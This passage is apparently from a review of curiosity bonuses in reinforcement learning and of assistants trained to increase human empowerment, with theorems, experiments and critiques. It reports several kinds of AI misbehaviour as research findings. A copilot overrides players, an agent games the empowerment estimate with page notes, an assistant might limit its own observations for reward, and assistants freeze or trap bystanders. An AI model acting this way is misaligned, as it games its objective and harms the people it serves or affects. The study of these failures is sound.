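$$T \ge \frac{\bar\lambda H_0}{A\,\varepsilon}$$

steps, where $\bar\lambda$ is the largest weight used. With six equally likely hypotheses, a weight of 2, $A = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is about 143 steps.

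The assumption about $A$ is restrictive because $A$ compares hypotheses only by the losses they predict. Two hypotheses can predict completely different measurements but the same loss, which makes $A$ zero and leaves no guarantee. This always happens if the agent has no task and seeks only information.

The second theorem concerns regret when the agent repeatedly chooses where to measure an unknown smooth function, modelled as a Gaussian process. If the true loss changes by at most $L$ times the change in the outcome, then with high probability

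$$R_T \le \bar\lambda_T\,\rho_T + L\, c_T\sqrt{T \rho_T} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t$$

Here $\rho_T$ is the most information that $T$ measurements can provide, $c_T$ is a factor that typically grows slowly, and $B_t$ is the largest possible error in the agent's estimate of its loss. The average loss shrinks to zero only if all three terms grow more slowly than $T$. If the loss estimate has a permanent bias, the last term grows linearly with $T$.

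The experiments are consistent with this. One simple test had six hidden states and four actions, only one of which separated the states well. With too little curiosity, the agent did not learn reliably. In a one-dimensional search, regret was lowest when the weight on curiosity was small but sufficient, and larger weights led to unnecessary exploration.

Li and colleagues also simulated sensors tracking a chemical plume. The agent needed a larger weight when measurements revealed less about the unknown, but too large a weight made its estimates worse. In a power-grid task with 40 design variables, a constant bias in the loss estimate made regret grow roughly linearly. They ran each test only five times, and their error bars show a fifth of a standard deviation, so small differences between the curves mean little.

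### Do the two results conflict?

In the lever example, suppose the agent knows that the best lever pays 0.55 on average, but not which lever that is. Leaving aside the noise in single payments, the second lever, with its estimate of 0.45, has an expected loss of 0.1 and a gain of 0.005 nats, so the gain offsets the loss only if its weight is at least 20. The first lever has a loss of 0.05 and gives no information, so no weight can offset its loss. Sufficient curiosity therefore requires a weight of at least 20, and with that weight the agent picks the second lever. With a weight of 1, the condition fails and the agent keeps picking the first lever, so it never finds the best one.

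If the agent does not know about the 0.55, it may treat 0.5 as the best possible payment. The first lever then has no estimated loss and scores zero whatever the weight, so the main step of the proof holds even for an agent that never tries the second lever again. But the loss estimate is wrong by 0.05 at every step, so the last term of the bound grows linearly. Accurate loss estimates are therefore as important as curiosity. In the one-dimensional search, Li and colleagues calculated the best achievable value from the true function, which an agent would not normally know.

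The required weight can also grow with the number of measurements. Suppose the agent has measured the best option $n$ times with noise of standard deviation 1, and no other option offers a better ratio. The expected loss from its remaining uncertainty is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, and the next measurement gives about $1/(2n)$ nats. The threshold is then about $1.6\sqrt{n}$, or 16 after 100 measurements and 160 after 10,000. Kandemir and Çelikok find the same growth. They describe the earlier theorem as covering a different setting with a tuned weight, and show that Gaussian processes have the same mismatch between information and error.

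The theorems do not contradict each other, because one shows that a constant weight can fail, while the other assumes a weight that always stays above a moving threshold. The settings also differ. Measuring a function at one point does not change which measurements are available next, but when an agent moves between states, its next options depend on where its earlier actions took it.

Measurement noise weakens the positive result. The calculation above leaves this noise out of the loss, and so does a step in the proof by Li and colleagues. In their one-dimensional search, however, the loss depends on the noisy measurement, so its expected value never falls below 0.04. Sufficient curiosity then requires the weighted information to be at least 0.04 at every step, so the first term of the bound grows at least in proportion to $T$. The bound still limits the total loss, but it no longer shows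 that the average loss shrinks to zero.

Their practical advice also conflicts with the threshold. They suggest starting with a large weight and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident, but the threshold can rise as the agent learns. Information gain shrinks by itself, so lowering its weight makes the bonus shrink faster than $1/n$.

### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

The four-state world in which an agent abandons the best action is a worst case built for a particular weight. If the weight is ten times larger, the agent may try the best action about a hundred times as often before abandoning it, and the loss per episode that the proof guarantees is about ten times smaller. A fixed weight can therefore be adequate for a fixed task. If two actions differ in value by 0.1, about 100 visits are enough to tell them apart, and a weight of 20 is roughly enough to offset the error until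 then. A difference of 0.01 requires about 10,000 visits and a weight of 200. But the designer usually does not know the difference in advance, which makes the weight hard to choose.

Abandoning an action can also be reasonable. According to Kandemir and Çelikok, Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus shrinking as $1/n$ comes close to the best performance a Bayesian agent can expect under its prior, even though the bonus fails in some worlds. Retesting every rejected action gives up reward, and for most plausible worlds the loss may exceed the benefit. A valid width makes sense when a guarantee is needed for every world, but someone who trusts the prior may be better off without one.

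The negative results are proofs about constructed worlds, so they don't measure how often agents fail in practice. The preprint is also new. It discloses that AI agents found the counterexamples and reports that the authors themselves checked the work repeatedly.

Experiments on more ordinary tasks are encouraging. Caron and colleagues proved that information gain fades, but their proof gives no limit on the regret along the way. They also tested information gain in four mazes where the only reward was at the goal. An agent that combined it with planning generally reached the goal in far fewer steps than agents with only one of the two, especially in the harder mazes. In tests with a four-legged robot in a small and a large open maze, where the robot was also rewarded for walking, the combined agent was the only one of the four tested to solve both.

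In these mazes the agent has to find one large reward, whereas in the constructed worlds it has to choose between two actions with nearly equal values. A bonus that shrinks too fast to help the agent choose between such actions can still last long enough for it to find a large reward.

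## Assistants trained to increase a person's empowerment

The agents in the earlier sections sought control or knowledge for themselves, but designers can also train an assistant to increase someone else's control. Most assistants instead rely on *goal inference*, which means they work out what a person wants from what the person does, then help with that. If such an assistant guesses wrong, it can leave the person worse off than having no assistant. An assistant that increases the person's empowerment doesn't have to guess, because it makes more outcomes reachable, which helps with most goals.

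### Clearing a path

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want B and opens only that one. A robot that instead raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person doesn't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

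Their assistant's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where $R_{\text{original}}$ covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ is the weight on the person's empowerment. They first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move the blocks. The table shows the results of 100 trials with the person shut in at the centre.

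| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, one correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal. The empowerment assistant never got stuck this way, but the person took almost twice as long with it as with an assistant that inferred the goal accurately.

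Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's inputs but couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random flights from each state and used the variance of the final positions. This substitute assumes that noise is small and the same everywhere. Otherwise, random movement would count as control, and the slippery floor from the first grid example would score well.

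Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot, compared with 17% with a copilot trained without the bonus. They also found the game easier and rated their control higher, but the difference in control ratings wasn't significant after a correction for the number of survey questions.

### Does more empowerment mean more reward?

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, switched to effective empowerment, the information that the person's actual actions carry about later states. They also derived a link to reward. If $J$ is the person's average reward over all the goals the person might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

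$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

The theorem assumes that the person chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's value, at a rate set by $\beta$. It also assumes that the possible goals cover all states evenly, that the person can eventually reach any state, and that the measure of empowerment covers a long enough time horizon.

With $\beta = 1$, an effective empowerment of 0.01 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and 0.04 nats guarantees at least 0.54. As with the other lower bounds, the actual reward can fall while the guaranteed minimum rises. For example, an assistant could raise empowerment from 0.01 to 0.04 nats while the person's actual reward fell from 0.8 to 0.6.

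The proof also depends on information that has little to do with control. Over a very long horizon, one action hardly affects where the person ends up. The action still carries information about later states, but mainly because the person's goal influences both. Someone who walks into a kitchen today probably likes cooking and will probably be in a kitchen next month, even though today's walk doesn't cause them to be there.

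The step from information to reward also seems doubtful. It bounds the information in the person's actions by the square of the average reward, which the lemma behind it doesn't justify. Suppose one of 100 actions is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, each is equally likely to be the good one, and $\beta = 1$. The person's choice then carries about 0.0097 nats of information about which action is good, roughly a hundred times the proof's bound.

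The experiments are better evidence. In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together, the assistant worked with a network trained to imitate human players, not with real people. In a cramped kitchen, the pair earned an average reward of 91 with the new method, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random, 39 when it inferred its partner's reward, and 5 with the earlier method of Du and colleagues. The new method also scored highest in the other two kitchens, though in one it scored only 8.4, against about 6 for each alternative.

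### Letting the programmer decide

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. Such assistants often write a large block of code that is mostly right but contains one wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the obvious parts and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

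A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If the person's action is the next token $\ell_{n+1}$, effective empowerment is the information that this token carries about the later text $\ell^+$. A token can't carry more information than its own entropy, so

$$I(\ell_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

where $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far. When the next token is nearly certain, the programmer gives up almost no influence by letting the assistant write it. Ellis and colleagues estimate the entropy from a single example, as minus the logarithm of the probability that a language model gives to the text the programmer actually wrote. They then build the training data as follows:

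1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Calculate the probability of the text after the cut, multiplying in one token at a time.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a chosen threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that stretch.

With $\eta = 0.32$, the combined probability of the tokens has to stay above 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 98%, 95%, 95% and 50%, the assistant learns to write the first three, whose combined probability is 88%. Adding the fourth would lower it to 44%.

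This method needs no human feedback. Gemma-3-27B, a language model, wrote the programs as attempts at 4,138 programming-contest questions, and failed attempts were included. The model that calculated the probabilities was given only the code so far, not the question. A common bug can therefore count as obvious text.

In the simulated tests, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 contest problems. It accepted or rejected each of the assistant's suggestions, then wrote up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows the share of problems solved with the empowerment-trained assistant beside the best result from assistants that had no special training or that learned to write stretches of fixed or random length.

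| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empowerment training | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Most of these differences are large, though the one in the fifth row is about the size of the standard error. Empowerment training also scored highest in every row on a measure that subtracts points for text the programmer has to read or write. But the comparison doesn't include a programmer working alone, so it is unclear how much the trained assistants helped and how much they merely interfered less.

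Ellis and colleagues also ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had the empowerment training, and the other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen participants said they would enjoy the empowerment-trained assistant more in practice. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that majority could easily be due to chance.

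Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9 for the other assistant. If accepted suggestions were of about average length, however, people deleted a larger share of the trained assistant's text, 22% compared with 16%.

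The study shows that people liked an assistant that interrupted them less, but not that they solved more problems or that the empowerment calculation worked better than some other way of making suggestions shorter and rarer. The training also optimises only weakly, because the assistant copies selected text and never searches for behaviour that would raise an empowerment score. We therefore can't infer from the good results what a strong optimiser would do with the same estimate.

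### Empowerment as a measure of ability

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses effective empowerment to measure an agent's capability without a list of tasks. The method turns text into vectors and learns to tell an agent's real later observations from unrelated ones, scoring them once with knowledge of the agent's action and once without. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action influences what happens later.

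In small text-based games, where Song and colleagues could also calculate empowerment directly, the rank correlation between their estimates and the calculated values was 0.80 to 0.94. The estimates stayed accurate when the same position was described in different words. They also report that estimated empowerment correlates strongly with average reward, both in the games and in more realistic tests of web browsing and tool use. When they added obstacles to a grid or disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, both empowerment (relative to its maximum) and reward fell.

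However, nobody trained these agents to raise the estimate. A capable model tends to choose effective actions and complete tasks, so capability alone could explain the whole correlation. Training on the estimate would also reward other ways of raising it. For example, a web agent could leave a different note on a page after each action, so that later observations reveal which action it took. This would raise the estimate without completing any tasks. A direct test would train agents on the estimate and check whether their task reward rises.

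A perfect agent can even have the lowest effective empowerment. Suppose an agent has one fixed goal and always takes the same best action in each situation. Because the situation determines the action, the action adds no information about the future, and effective empowerment is zero. An agent that acts at random scores higher. In the small games, Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which made the actions vary. The correlation they found may not hold for agents that always do the same job.

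### Control the person does not want

The clearest evidence that this kind of assistance can go wrong comes from Lunar Lander. When Du and colleagues put too much weight on the empowerment bonus, the copilot overrode the player and hovered instead of landing. This is partly because a craft in the air can reach more places than one on the ground, so by definition it has more empowerment. The estimate of empowerment also contributes, because it depends on where random thrusts could take the lander and so doesn't fall when the copilot overrides the player.

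Du and colleagues avoided the problem with a small weight, 0.001, which they found by trying values between 0.00001 and 10 with simulated pilots. As future work, they suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. In the grid, for example, an assistant that had put a block on the real goal could switch to empowerment and move the block away.

Myers and colleagues raise the problem of commitments. A couple who have a child give up many other options, such as some holiday destinations, and we wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them for that reason. Effective empowerment is a partial answer, because it counts only outcomes that the person's own behaviour leads to. But it still favours varied behaviour, and a commitment makes behaviour less varied. None of these experiments gave the person such a commitment, so the objection is untested.

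### Options the person cannot use

Potential empowerment counts everything a person could do, including things they don't know about or lack the skill to do. Suppose an assistant unlocks the back exit of a building, but a visitor inside doesn't know the exit exists. The visitor's potential empowerment rises, although nothing has changed for them in practice.

With effective empowerment, the assistant gets no credit for unlocking the back exit until the visitor uses it. This removes the false credit but creates the opposite problem. If the visitor has always used the front door and the assistant can't tell them about the back exit, the assistant has no reason to unlock it.

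This point is also supported only by argument. In the grid experiments by Du and colleagues, the assistant correctly assumed that the person could move into any free neighbouring cell. The method of Myers and colleagues did much better than the older one on grids with more blocks. They attribute this to an estimator that copes better with complexity, so the result doesn't show whether ignoring unused options also helped.

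### A wrong model of the person

An assistant that doesn't infer goals still needs some model of what the person does. The code assistant uses a language model's predictions for this. A programmer with an unusual style would look unpredictable and get very short suggestions. One who starts a program in the standard way but wants to do something new with it might get suggestions that are too long.

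The evidence is indirect. Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.32 in the simulations, but people in a pilot study tended to prefer 4, which lets the assistant continue until the total probability drops to about 6%. A setting that suits simulated programmers may therefore not suit real ones. Ellis and colleagues tested only contest problems and expect that everyday code may need a better model.

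The benefit also varied between simulated pilots in Lunar Lander. The bonus raised successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that chose the wrong action 30% of the time, but made almost no difference for one that repeated its previous action 85% of the time.

Myers and colleagues add that the assistant has to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a simulation. They also warn that an assistant that can limit its own observations might do so to get more reward.

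### Effects on other people

Even an assistant with a perfect model of its user can take control away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, call this *bystander disempowerment*. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting for less, when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The harm relative to a reference policy is

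$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi)$$

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if $D_B$ is positive.

Their theorem concerns *trade-off actions*, which increase the user's present and future empowerment and reduce the bystander's. Suppose the assistant takes five more such actions than the reference policy would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander then loses at least 1 bit from these actions, so if everything else the assistant does restores at most 0.6 bits, the net loss is at least 0.4 bits. This is close to simple arithmetic, because the theorem assumes a limit on all the other effects and doesn't predict when an assistant will choose trade-off actions.

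Yang and colleagues measured how often the harm occurs in random 5-by-5 grids with walls and boxes, where the user and the bystander each walked to goals that kept changing. They trained assistants with four levels of ability, either to raise the user's empowerment or to help with the user's inferred goal. The table shows the share of 100 layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

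| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always increase harm. With the empowerment objective, letting the assistant move any box significantly reduced the rate of harm, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. With goal inference, letting the assistant freeze the bystander led to harm in almost every case.

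Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allowed for interference and had less reason to prevent it. That assumption was wrong, because the bystander took planned routes, but it seems to have benefited the bystander here.

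The 96% is much too high to be chance, but the lower rates are hard to interpret. If any decrease counts as harm, however small, an assistant whose effects on the bystander were pure chance would still appear harmful in about half the layouts. The random assistant is also an odd baseline for the last row, because it sometimes freezes the bystander too, which makes it easier to beat.

Individual layouts show how the harm happens. One assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner by a box because the user never needed to go there. That assistant did nothing to the bystander, but an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box.

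One possible fix is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, in which people needed a key to enter their goal. Maximising only the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less.

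Someone therefore has to decide how much each person's control should count, and equal weights are only one option. Myers and colleagues point out that reversing the sign would train an assistant to reduce a chosen person's control, such as a political opponent's. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is realistic in a grid with one bystander but much less realistic in a busy hospital.
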